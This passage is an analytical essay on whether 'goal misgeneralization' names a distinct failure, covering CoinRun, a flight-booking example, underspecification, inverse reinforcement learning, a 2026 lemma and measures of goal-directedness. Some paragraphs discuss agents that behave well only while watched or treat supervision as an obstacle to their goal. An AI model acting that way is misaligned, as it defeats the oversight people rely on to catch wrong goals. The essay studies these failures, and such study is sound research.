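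A sceptic could use this to describe CoinRun rather well without mentioning a goal. The agent satisfies "avoid enemies" and "cross gaps" but violates "collect the coin". Separate requirements therefore capture much of the difference between competent and incompetent failure, which a single score would hide. But the guarantee covers only the requirements in T. If nobody thinks to include coins in the middle of a level, the agent passes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that choosing requirements that faithfully express what people want is an open problem.

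A goal attribution might be useful even to someone who cares only about behaviour, because it can help them choose what to test. A deployed system's surroundings differ from its training in thousands of ways, most of them harmless, and nobody can test them all. An engineer who suspects that the paperclip agent's goal is paperclips, and that supervision obstructs that goal, has a reason to test the agent without supervision before testing it on a different day of the week. The warning that behaviour may not generalize applies to both changes, so it gives no reason to try one first. The suspicion could be wrong, in which case the goal attribution would waste the engineer's time.

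The gap between past and future behaviour also grows as systems become more capable. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour then becomes a weaker sign of alignment, because a system with other aims may behave well when that serves those aims. It also calls the current evidence for deliberate scheming limited and often anecdotal. Plaut could accept both statements, since he expects some agents to behave differently when nobody is watching.

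Plaut also keeps more of the goal vocabulary than his argument seems to require. He offers the behavioural framing as a complement to the goal-based one, and he thinks it matters whether an unsafe agent was trying to be safe or never tried. Behaviour can sometimes reveal that difference, because someone who is trying and failing will usually do better once they have the missing information, while someone who isn't trying will not. Plaut calls goal misgeneralization "particularly nefarious" because the agent may pursue the wrong goal capably. Anyone who thinks the term only relabels a known error would have to explain why it needs singling out.

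### The complaint about the other word

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that AI systems may end up with bad goals but objects to the term "misgeneralization". *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (Soares, 2023) describes two systems that tell people jokes, buy them flowers and listen to their troubles during training. The first cares about "making people happy", but its concept of happiness differs from ours in extreme cases. Once it becomes powerful, it locks everyone in separate cells and drugs them with opiates. The second had a mixture of other drives, for things like energy and memory, and never cared about happiness. Those drives happened to balance in training so that it acted kindly. When its abilities grow, the balance shifts, and it spends its resources on things that have little to do with happiness.

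Soares thinks these problems need different solutions. For the first, developers have to make the system's concept match theirs even in cases that only a very powerful system could bring about. For the second, they have to get the system to care about one particular thing in the first place. He finds "misgeneralization" misleading for both, but more so for the second, which he compares to human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but people later invented condoms. They had never been aiming at genetic fitness, so they weren't wrongly extending a concept of it to new circumstances.

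Soares's practical worry is that the term makes the problem sound like a lack of skill, which a smarter system would overcome. He agrees that a smarter system will understand "happiness" better, and notes that GPT-4 could already explain why drugging isolated people doesn't count as happiness. But a system can know what people mean by a word without that knowledge guiding what it does.

This is also a problem for the sceptic. People generally expect ordinary errors to become rarer as models improve and see more data, and Shah and colleagues themselves list greater scale among the things that often improve robustness. If Soares is right, some failures will remain even after the system has all the knowledge it needs. The agent that followed its misleading partner is a small and weak example, since its inputs included the negative rewards it was collecting, but receiving those numbers is much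 less than understanding what they mean.

Several people defended the word in the comments. Steven Byrnes takes "generalization" to be a neutral description of a system learning in some situations and then acting in others. In his view, the "mis-" expresses the programmer's standard, as when a programmer says her software did the wrong thing. Another commenter thought the word still suggests too strongly that there is one natural, correct way to generalize, and proposed "malgeneralization", but worried that people would think the "mal-" was short for "malicious". A third argued that "misgeneralizes" applies to the goal an observer would ascribe to the system. On that reading, the CoinRun agent resembles an image classifier that seems to recognise huskies but has learned to recognise snow.

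Lauro Langosco, lead author of the CoinRun paper, disagreed about which of the two cases the term covers. If developers reward a system for making people happy and it makes them happy with drugs, it is still doing well by the training objective, so he would call that misspecification. He would apply "goal misgeneralization" only to the second case, which is the one Soares thinks the word fits worst.

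Langosco's answer depends on what the reward would be in a situation that never came up in training. In CoinRun the reward is a line of code, so anyone can work out what the reward would be for a coin in a new place. This is harder to work out for "happiness". If the reward came from counting smiles, the drugged prisoners might score well, and the fault would lie in the reward. If it came from people's considered judgements about their lives, the prisoners would score terribly, and the system would have misgeneralized. Langosco himself called it "generally sketchy" to extend a reward function beyond the training distribution, and said he knew of no definition without flaws of a similar size.

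Another commenter argued that the two cases are the same, because in both the system has acquired the wrong goal. That is true at the level of description the term uses, but it does not much help a developer decide what to change.

### What would settle it

Sceptics have shown that the word "goal" encourages people to believe things the experiments don't establish, but defenders have shown that they can define the failure without those beliefs. Analysing the words therefore can't settle whether the failure deserves its own name. That depends on facts about the failures, and there are six checks to make.

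- *Cause.* Does goal misgeneralization arise in some way that other out-of-distribution errors don't? If all of them come from training data that several functions fit equally well, the sceptic is right on this point.
- *Prediction.* Someone who attributes a goal to a system should be able to predict what it will do in situations they haven't yet seen, and do so better than a rival with a simple rule such as "move right and dodge whatever is in the way".
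- *Boundary.* Two people looking at the same failure should usually agree on whether the system stayed competent and what it was competent at. The husky classifier is a hard case, since it is very good at detecting snow and doesn't act at all.
- *Error patterns.* Researchers know some regularities about ordinary errors, for example that performance in training often predicts performance on rather different tests. The term is more useful if goal misgeneralization breaks such regularities, and Plaut and colleagues' finding that several established out-of-distribution detectors did poorly in CoinRun hints that it might.
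- *Harm.* A competent system working toward the wrong thing could do more damage than one that has stopped working. It could also do less, if the wrong thing is harmless.
- *Remedies.* An engineer who learns that a failure was goal misgeneralization should have some reason to do something different, such as vary a particular feature of the training data or have the system ask for help.

The term doesn't have to pass all six. Heart attacks and strokes often have the same cause, a blood clot, but doctors need both words because the damage and the treatment differ. Prediction probably matters most, because critics and defenders both accept that attributing a goal to a system is useful only if it predicts something new. Plaut cares about bad goals because they predict bad behaviour, and Belrose and Pope accept talk of a goal where it compactly explains what a system does.

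## Checking the cause: what training leaves undetermined

Shah and colleagues explain goal misgeneralization with the standard account of why any learned system generalizes badly, which initially favours the sceptic. They add a condition about the system's resulting behaviour but none about its cause. If goal misgeneralization has a cause of its own, the best candidate is a condition that Langosco and colleagues place on the training environment.

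### Two functions with the same score

A learning system has adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. Each setting of θ gives a function f_θ that turns inputs into outputs, such as labels for a classifier or moves for an agent. Misgeneralization becomes possible when two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well in training but f_θ₁ and f_θ₂ behave differently on later inputs. If f_θ₁ does what the designers wanted but training returns θ₂, the system can fail badly, and nobody could have predicted the failure from its training score.

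The parameter values that training produces depend partly on chance, such as the random values they start with. They also depend on inductive bias, the tendency of a particular kind of network and training algorithm to learn some functions more readily than others. In CoinRun, inductive bias seems to have mattered more, since the agents learned to run right with every random seed the researchers used.

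Langosco and colleagues also found signs of inductive bias inside the agent, which has an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. When they made the wall at the end of the level passable, the actor continued through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The two components had learned different proxies from the same levels.

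The same argument applies to the agent that got stuck when researchers turned its view upside down. No training episode had an inverted view, so a function that could handle one would have scored no better than a function that couldn't. A capability failure and a misplaced goal can therefore both come from training data that didn't determine how the agent would behave on new inputs.

### Alice's flights

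Shah and colleagues give a small numerical example. Alice wants an AI assistant to book her flights. The assistant describes each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night (1 for yes, 0 for no). It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and books the flight with the highest total. It looks for weights that would have led to the choices Alice made in the past.

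Alice's true weights are [−1, −5, −3] for cost, stops and night. She dislikes all three, and stops most of all. The assistant happens to learn [1, −5, 2], which means that it dislikes stops but *likes* high prices and night flights. The training data consist of two choices, and both sets of weights get both of them right:

| Choice | Flight | Total with Alice's weights | Total with the learned weights |
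| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | **Cost 7, non-stop, night (chosen)** | −10 | 9 |
| 1 | Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| 1 | Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| 2 | **Cost 8, non-stop, night (chosen)** | −11 | 10 |
| 2 | Cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| 2 | Cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |

The chosen flight has to beat or equal two others each time, which gives four inequalities:

- 7θ_cost + θ_night ≥ 4θ_cost + θ_stops + θ_night
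- 7θ_cost + θ_night ≥ 8θ_cost + θ_stops
- 8θ_cost + θ_night ≥ 5θ_cost + θ_stops + θ_night
- 8θ_cost + θ_night ≥ 7θ_cost + θ_stops

Two of these simplify to θ_stops ≤ 3θ_cost. The other two become θ_stops ≤ θ_night − θ_cost and θ_stops ≤ θ_night + θ_cost. The training data therefore require only that the weight on stops be low enough compared with the other two, because Alice picked the only non-stop flight both times. If θ_stops is −5, the weight on cost can be anything from about −1.67 upwards, and the weight on night flights can be positive or negative.

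The assistant chooses badly when Alice has several non-stop flights to choose from. Suppose one costs 4 and leaves by day, and another costs 8 and leaves at night. Under her own weights they score −4 and −11, so she would take the day flight. Under the learned weights they score 4 and 10, so the assistant books the night flight. In Shah and colleagues' test, it also picks the worst flight by Alice's standards.

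This case meets the definition of goal misgeneralization. The assistant is capable of serving Alice's goal, since changing three numbers counts as a little tuning, but its actual behaviour serves another goal perfectly. It also has a goal in about as literal a sense as possible, because it computes a reward and picks whatever maximizes it, so the complaint that "goal" is only a loose summary of behaviour doesn't apply. Yet the cause is still just a set of inequalities with too many solutions.

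### The same gap without a goal

Models that nobody would describe as having goals fail in the same way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine that difference but not β or D separately.

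Suppose the observed growth rate of infections is 0.2 per day. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with an infectious period of ten days fits, and so does a rate of 1.2 with a period of one day. In the model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues obtained forecasts that differed by orders of magnitude from parameters that fitted the early data identically. The forecast depended on the initial value the fitting procedure used for the infectious period.

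This is very close to what happened with Alice's flights. In both cases, the data fix only a combination of quantities, while the later situation depends on each quantity separately. The difference is that the epidemic model has no goal. The problem also occurs outside simulations. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from people's genes, each using a different selection from groups of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. The predictors did about equally well on British people like those in the training data, but their performance varied far more on people whom the study classed as non-British.

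Some out-of-distribution errors have a different cause, though. D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failure, where the predictor that scores best in training has to rely on something that won't hold later. For instance, a skin-cancer classifier may get the best training score only if it uses the ink marks that doctors drew around suspicious lesions, because the doctors knew things the photographs don't show.

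Someone investigating a failure can therefore check whether a system that did the intended thing would have scored as well in training. If it would have scored worse, the training data or the feedback favoured the wrong behaviour, and the investigator should look there before talking about a misgeneralized goal. CoinRun passes this check, since going for the coin earned full reward on every training level. But the epidemic forecasts pass it too, so the check doesn't distinguish them from CoinRun.

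A defender might reply that goal misgeneralization leaves something more specific undetermined, namely a reward. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who infer rewards from behaviour, have faced this difficulty from the start, because many reward functions fit any given behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the difficulty into two parts.

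They call one part representational. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes what an agent should do, so there is no point in trying to tell such reward functions apart. Doubling Alice's weights, for example, would always lead to the same bookings. They also include the fact that a constant reward makes all behaviour optimal. They call the other part experimental. Two reward functions can both explain what an agent did in the environments where someone watched it, yet require different behaviour elsewhere. Alice's true weights and the learned ones differ in this way.

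The constraints have the same form as in the flight example. For a known environment and a fully observed optimal policy, the possible rewards are the solutions to a set of linear inequalities, and each new environment adds more inequalities. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely design the environments can remove the experimental part completely, with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. Progress is less certain with ordinary data. If Alice had also chosen the day flight at cost 4 over the night flight at cost 8, that choice would have ruled out [1, −5, 2] but not [0.5, −5, −3], which still favours expensive flights.

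Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization analogous to this experimental kind of unidentifiability. The analogy isn't exact, because in reinforcement learning the designers know and supply the reward, whereas in inverse reinforcement learning somebody has to guess it. But it supports the defender's modest claim that goal misgeneralization differs from ordinary shortcut learning in what training leaves undetermined, even though the cause is the same. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes the difference as one of emphasis, on shortcut reward functions instead of shortcut policies.

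### What the 2026 lemma proves

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal version of the argument. The paper is mainly about whether training can guarantee that an AI system will honestly report its beliefs, including on matters its developers can't check, but it also proves a general lemma about goal misgeneralization.

Let S be the set of distributions available for training and U the utility function (the objective) that the developers train on. A policy is optimal on a distribution if no other policy has a higher expected utility there. The lemma uses three definitions:

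- Training is *ambiguous* between U and another utility function Ũ if, on every distribution in S, exactly the same policies are optimal for both.
- Ũ *substantially diverges* from U if there is some distribution on which every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by U.
- An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions, with respect to a utility function, if it follows an optimal policy on every one of them.

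On this account, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it is robustly capable on S with respect to U, but on some new distributions it is robustly capable with respect to Ũ and does very badly by U. The lemma assumes that the training method might return *any* agent that is robustly capable on S. Under that assumption, if training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the method may return an agent that misgeneralizes its goal.

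The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ on every distribution. Because training is ambiguous, this agent is also optimal for U throughout S, so the method might return it. On the distribution where Ũ diverges from U, the agent is still optimal for Ũ but scores very badly on U.

Friedl and colleagues apply this to an AI trained to label code as correct or faulty, using training labels that are always right. It might learn to give the true label or the label a human engineer would give. These labels differ on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to spot, and correct feedback on easier code isn't enough to tell which one the AI has learned to give.

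In the lemma, "may" means that the developers can't rule the outcome out given what they know, and the lemma attaches no probability to it. The lemma also sets inductive bias aside by assuming that training might return any capable agent. It therefore doesn't apply to developers who have good reason to think that their method favours the intended goal.

More importantly for the sceptic's case, the proof assumes the agent's competence. It selects an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere, without showing that training tends to produce such agents. An agent that is optimal on every distribution in S but stands still on all the others is also robustly capable on S. By the same assumption, the method might return that agent, and standing still would usually be a capability failure. The reasoning that shows goal misgeneralization is possible therefore shows that ordinary breakdown is possible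 too. Unlike ordinary breakdown, goal misgeneralization also requires a second objective that is indistinguishable from the intended one during training.

Goal misgeneralization can also occur when training doesn't leave the goal exactly ambiguous. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* considers training in which a small share α of the levels distinguish the proxy from the true goal. If the reward is scaled so that an agent's total on each level lies between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so it loses at most α on average. Real training only finds a policy within some margin ε of the best one. If α is no bigger than ε, the agent that pursues the proxy is within that margin.

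In experiments with a simulated mouse in mazes, ordinary training still produced misgeneralization in two of three games until about 10% of the levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. In the third game, 1% was enough to prevent it, and Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in CoinRun. So an investigator who finds a few training examples that contradict the proxy hasn't shown that there were enough to stop the model from learning it.

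### Whether varied training is a cause of its own

Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. One, the existence of a proxy, is the equal-fit account applied to rewards. Any distinct cause must therefore lie in the other, which is that training be varied enough to produce robust skills.

There is a decent argument that goal misgeneralization has a different cause from ordinary out-of-distribution error. People usually expect more varied training to reduce out-of-distribution error. But training a CoinRun agent on more kinds of obstacle, with the coin always at the far end, should make it better at reaching the far end even when the coin is elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues write that preventing the failure takes "diversity of a different sort". Friedl and colleagues draw on a consistent theoretical result. Under certain assumptions, an agent that acts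 optimally across a wide enough range of shifts must have learned an accurate causal model of its environment. The result takes the agent's utility function as given. So variety can force a system to model the world accurately without forcing it to learn the right goal, and a defender can say that this difference is the distinct cause.

I don't think the argument quite works, although the lopsidedness is real. Langosco and colleagues describe a maze where the start and the goal never move in training, and three policies that all solve it. When the conditions change, one policy goes to where the goal used to be, one has memorised a route and breaks down, and one finds the goal wherever it is. All three had equally unvaried training, so variety isn't strictly necessary for a misplaced goal and only makes the memorised route less likely.

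Alice's assistant is a clearer example, because it learned from only two choices. It remained competent because its designers built it to compare flights and pick the best one by its own weights. Langosco and colleagues' condition is sensible for the reinforcement learning agents they were writing about, which have to acquire most of their skills in training. But if competence can come from elsewhere, varied training is just one way to produce it and has no special role in producing the wrong goal.

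They also say that both conditions are weak, since nearly every real problem needs varied training and proxies are common, and that the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias. Inductive bias also decides between equally good functions in the ordinary account. Varied training may influence inductive bias in ways nobody has worked out yet. Brown and Young found that agents trained on a more diverse set of features went on to pursue more goals, and that the order in which agents trained on two goals affected their later behaviour if the goals shared a feature. This shows that training history shapes which goals an agent ends up with, but it could also shape the habits of a system without goals.

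The CoinRun agent missed the coin because, as the sceptic says, training never separated the coin from the end of the level. Varied training doesn't explain that error, but it helps explain why the agent ran all the way to the wall instead of falling into the first pit.

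## Testing whether a goal predicts behaviour better than a simpler rule

Goal misgeneralization and other out-of-distribution errors can both come from training data that leaves too much open, so knowing the cause of a failure doesn't tell an engineer which description to use. A goal attribution is still worth making if it gives a better forecast of what the system will do next. There is a simple procedure for finding out whether it does:

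1. Name a candidate goal, such as reaching the right-hand end of the level.
2. Name some rival descriptions that mention no goal, such as "press right, and jump when something is in the way".
3. Find a situation where the candidate and the rivals predict different behaviour.
4. Put the system in that situation and see what it does.

The third step usually takes the most thought. The candidates all predict the same run on an ordinary CoinRun level, so watching more of those levels wouldn't help anyone choose a candidate.

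### The intentional stance

The idea that prediction is the right test comes from philosophy. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we predict its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict from the intentional stance really has beliefs and desires.

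Dennett uses the lectern in his lecture room to show that we can fit a goal to an object's behaviour without predicting that behaviour any better. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern would then stay put, and it does. But Dennett points out that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to match, so the intentional stance gives us no new prediction. The same objection applies to the claim that the agent stuck near the top of its map was pursuing the goal of staying there.

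A goal can be useful without predicting every move. If a chess player assumes that her opponent wants to win, she often can't name the next move, but she can narrow the many legal moves down to perhaps half a dozen sensible ones. Dennett also imagines Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement as he phones in an order for 500 shares. Unless they see him as placing an order, they miss that many other finger movements would have had the same effect on the market. Similarly, an engineer with a copy of the CoinRun network can compute its next move on any screen without mentioning goals, but she doesn't learn from this which changes to a level would leave the agent's destination the same.

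Dennett wrote in 1981 that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact. His earlier paper, *Intentional Systems* (1971), had said that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it. That sounds as if a system could have goals for one observer and none for another, a reading he later wanted to discourage.

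### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer watches a system and compares two families of descriptions, those that treat it as a *device*, which maps inputs directly to outputs, and those that treat it as an *agent*, which chooses the outputs that best serve a goal, with some rate of error. A thermostat is a borderline case because the device description, "if it is too cold, start heating", and the agent description, "keep the temperature near the setting", are about equally simple.

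The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The observer compared two families of explanation for its moves: devices, which chose each move based on the kind of cell in front of them and their last move, and agents, which headed for a balloon. The observer scored each family by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the triangle's actual moves. A lower score is better, and a difference of 2.3 means that the lower-scoring family gave those moves ten times the probability that the other did.

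When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agents scored 11.3 and the devices 18.2, where lower is better. The agents still did better (72.0 against 83.5) when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, so a system can count as an agent without being a very good one. When the triangle followed the walls, the devices scored 20.1 and the agents 45.6. The rule of turning whenever there is a wall in front predicts that path without assuming the triangle wants anything, though Orseau and colleagues note that an onlooker might be tempted to say "it wants to avoid walls".

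Langosco and colleagues built their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this method. Write τ for the path that a policy takes. The two families give it these probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d)

In the first formula, each R is a possible goal, written as a reward function. The term p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would take the path τ, and η_agt(R) is the weight the observer gives R before watching. The second formula does the same for the devices d. Each family's prediction is therefore a weighted average, or mixture, of its members' predictions. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new conditions and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ) for the paths it takes there.

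To check the definition, they computed both mixtures for paths from their three maze policies on a 20-by-20 grid. The misgeneralizing policy returns to the old goal square, and the robust policy finds the goal anywhere. The third policy, an example of capability failure, has memorised a route and moves at random for 50 steps unless it happens to cross that route. A fourth kind of path, in-distribution, goes to a goal that hasn't moved.

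| Kind of path | Score for agents | Score for devices | Probability that it is an agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Misgeneralizing | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The misgeneralizing path is about eight million times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture, a difference of 15.9 in natural log probability. The difference for the robust path is similar, at 20. Comparing the mixtures doesn't show whether the goal is right or wrong, so the definition of goal misgeneralization relies on low reward to identify a wrong goal.

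The capability failure counts as a device, but neither the devices nor the agents predicted its wandering path better than chance. Guessing at random among four directions for 50 steps gives a score of 50 × ln 4, which is also about 69. The devices did roughly as well as that, and the agents did slightly worse.

Langosco and colleagues wrote the four kinds of path themselves, so their table shows that the formula correctly sorts paths whose kind they already knew. They did not apply it to their trained agents. They say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that sensible weights for the goals are generally hard to choose.

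### How much depends on the rivals

The devices in the gridworld received only the type of cell they were facing (empty, wall, start or goal), whereas the agents received their row and column. A sceptic who wanted to describe the misgeneralizing policy without a goal would naturally suggest the rule "walk to the usual corner", but no device in the family could follow it because none had information about its position.

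The following calculation is an illustration, not a result from the paper. Suppose the old goal was in a corner, and we add a new device that takes the shortest path to that corner and slips as often as the agents do. Any given path then has the same probability, q, under this device as under an agent whose goal is the corner. Langosco and colleagues spread the agents' weight evenly over the accessible squares. If all 400 are accessible, the corner goal has a weight of about 1/400 and contributes q/400 to p_agt. Assume the other goals contribute very little. If the observer gives the new device a weight of w, it contributes w × q to p_dev, and the odds in favour of the agents are roughly 1 to 400w.

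| Weight on "walk to the usual corner" | Score for agents | Score for devices | Odds in favour of the agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (the original devices) | 14.1 | 30 | 8,000,000 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 14.1 | 21.9 | 2,500 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14.1 | 15.0 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 1 in 400 | 14.1 | 14.1 | Even |

The path is the same in every row. The evidence for a goal goes from overwhelming to none only because the list of rival explanations and their weights have changed.

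A defender can reply that "walk to the usual corner" is itself a goal, since it names a place and leaves the walker to work out the moves. A rule that mentions no destination has to list a move for every square. If all four directions are equally likely beforehand, each square that the path visits for the first time adds ln 4, or about 1.4, to the score, so even a device that knew its position would score about 28 on its first path of 20 steps. The agents predict better because a single destination determines the move on every square, as it also does in "walk to the usual corner".

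Orseau and colleagues make a more general version of the sceptic's point. If the devices include every possible computer program, with more weight on shorter ones, then some of them contain an interpreter that can run any agent. The agents' advantage can therefore never exceed the length of that interpreter's code. They suggest also penalising slow programs, which loosens this limit.

The choice of goals affects the result as much as the choice of devices. In one example, the triangle heads for the magenta balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. The devices scored 64.5, where lower is better. The triangle therefore looked like a device when agents had to keep one goal throughout, which scored 92.1, but like an agent when they could change goals, which scored 30.3.

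How much predictive value a goal adds therefore depends on which rival explanations the investigator compares it with, and anyone who reports it should list them. But an investigator can run a useful test without first deciding whether "walk to the usual corner" is a rule or a goal. If she blocks the usual route, a policy that can find its way to the corner will take a detour, while one that has memorised the moves will walk into the new wall.

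### Tests on trained agents

The four-step procedure works on trained networks even though nobody can compute the mixtures for them. Moving the coin in CoinRun ruled out the coin as the agent's goal. That left at least two candidates, reaching the end wall and going as far right as possible. Langosco and colleagues tested between these by making the end wall passable, and the agent went through it in all 114 runs that reached it.

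This is clear evidence for "right" over "wall", but it doesn't help much in choosing between a goal and a rule, because the sceptic's rule, "press right, and jump when something is in the way", predicts the same behaviour. A better test would be a level where the only way forward first leads back to the left. An agent whose goal is to get as far right as possible should turn back, while one following the rule would keep pressing against an obstacle.

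The same runs show a risk in inferring the agent's goal from its network. Someone who took the spot the critic valued most, just before the wall, to be the agent's goal would have expected the agent to stop there or come back, and would have been wrong every time. Langosco and colleagues also compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, but the coin made no discernible difference, so they don't suggest that the coin was the goal either.

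Mazes are a harder test for simple rules. In another experiment, a simulated mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. The rule "go up and right" doesn't explain this well, because the route through a maze often leads away from the corner first, and a mouse following it would get stuck in dead ends. Following the walls might eventually lead to the corner, but with many wasted steps, so the length of the mouse's route could rule out that explanation.

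Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region at the top right of the maze. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

The 2022 paper also tests a version of the earlier choice between colour and shape. After training on a yellow diagonal line, an agent went to a yellow gem instead of a red line in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. The description "it wants the yellow line" fitted training perfectly but gave no prediction for this choice. "It wants yellow things" fits the result, but if proposed afterwards, it only summarises what happened. It gains predictive value if it correctly predicts the next test, such as a choice between a yellow cross and a red one. One agent also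 can't show how common such a preference is. Brown and Young address that question with preference scores for hundreds of agents.

The keys-and-chests experiment shows how much the wording of a goal matters. The agent collects keys, each of which opens one chest, and gets reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was sensible. In the test the ratio was reversed, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

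A goal of owning as many keys as possible predicts the detours, but it doesn't predict everything the agent did. The game displays the keys that the player already holds in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect those. The simpler rule "move towards anything that looks like a key" predicts this quite well. This seems to support the sceptic, though a defender of the goal explanation could say that the agent's goal was to reach things that look like keys and that the researchers had worded it slightly wrongly.

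Keys can also distract a language model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports tests of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which had to reach a goal square on a grid presented as text. In one version, the grid contained a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. It still reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs, so its assigned task predicts its behaviour far better than "it wants keys" does. Attraction to the key mainly helps to predict its mistakes. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

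They also ruled out some simpler explanations by reflecting the grids, rotating them, and swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance, whereas a rule like "tend to go right" would have failed on a reflected grid. The same checks would be easy to add to many experiments of this kind.

### Measures of goal-directedness

Researchers have also tried to put a number on how goal-directed a system is. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose one based on how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese to its left or right, with equal probability. The observer considers policies that seek the cheese with every possible degree of skill, picks the one that best predicts the mouse, and subtracts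 the score for guessing:

goal-directedness = average of [ln(probability of the mouse's move under the best-fitting policy) − ln(1/2)]

If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the average of the first term is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing scores ln(1/2), or −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves.

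To adapt the example to goal misgeneralization, suppose that the cheese is always on the right in training and the mouse always goes right. "It wants the cheese" and "it wants to go right" then both score 0.69. If the cheese is later on the left in half of the trials and the mouse still always goes right, the score for wanting the cheese drops to zero, while the score for wanting to go right stays at 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues list this sensitivity to distribution shift as a limitation. They suggest that a system's true goals may be the ones that keep predicting its behaviour across shifts, but leave that idea for future work.

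Their measure also compares a goal with random behaviour, which is easier to beat than the alternative in the agents-and-devices method. A mouse that follows the rule "walk towards the smell" gets the full 0.69, so a high score shows that the behaviour is far from random, but a rule might predict it equally well. The score also depends on which outcomes the observer measures. If the observer counts the system's actions as outcomes, every policy without randomness gets the highest possible score, which is the lectern problem again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the actions out.

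Rajcic and Søgaard argue that measuring goal-directedness becomes computationally intractable once agents influence each other. In their example, a second mouse competes for the cheese, so each mouse's best move depends on what the other does. A mouse that moves away from the cheese might then be bluffing, or it might have a poor sense of smell. Langosco and colleagues also say that systems of several agents do not fit naturally into their framework.

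Low scores on a task are ambiguous in any case, because a system may fail through lack of ability or because it isn't really trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by comparing a model with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

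In one of their tasks, a model has to stack the two tallest blocks from a small set, and it can measure each block any number of times with a slightly unreliable ruler. As a hypothetical example, if choosing at random would give a 15 cm tower and full use of the model's abilities would give a 17 cm tower, a model that builds a 16 cm tower scores 0.5. They estimate a model's abilities by testing it on each part of the task alone. Most of the models they tested, all from early 2025 or before, scored below 1. Models often measured the blocks too few times when measuring was only one step in a larger task.

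Comparing a model's performance on the parts of a task with its performance on the whole helps in applying Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires that the system be capable of the intended goal. If the model does well on every part but badly on the whole, inability is an unlikely explanation. But a model can get a low score either because it has the wrong goal or because it isn't making full use of its abilities. To show that it has the wrong goal, an investigator would have to name another goal and show that the model makes nearly full use of its abilities in pursuing it.

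### Why a goal is not enough

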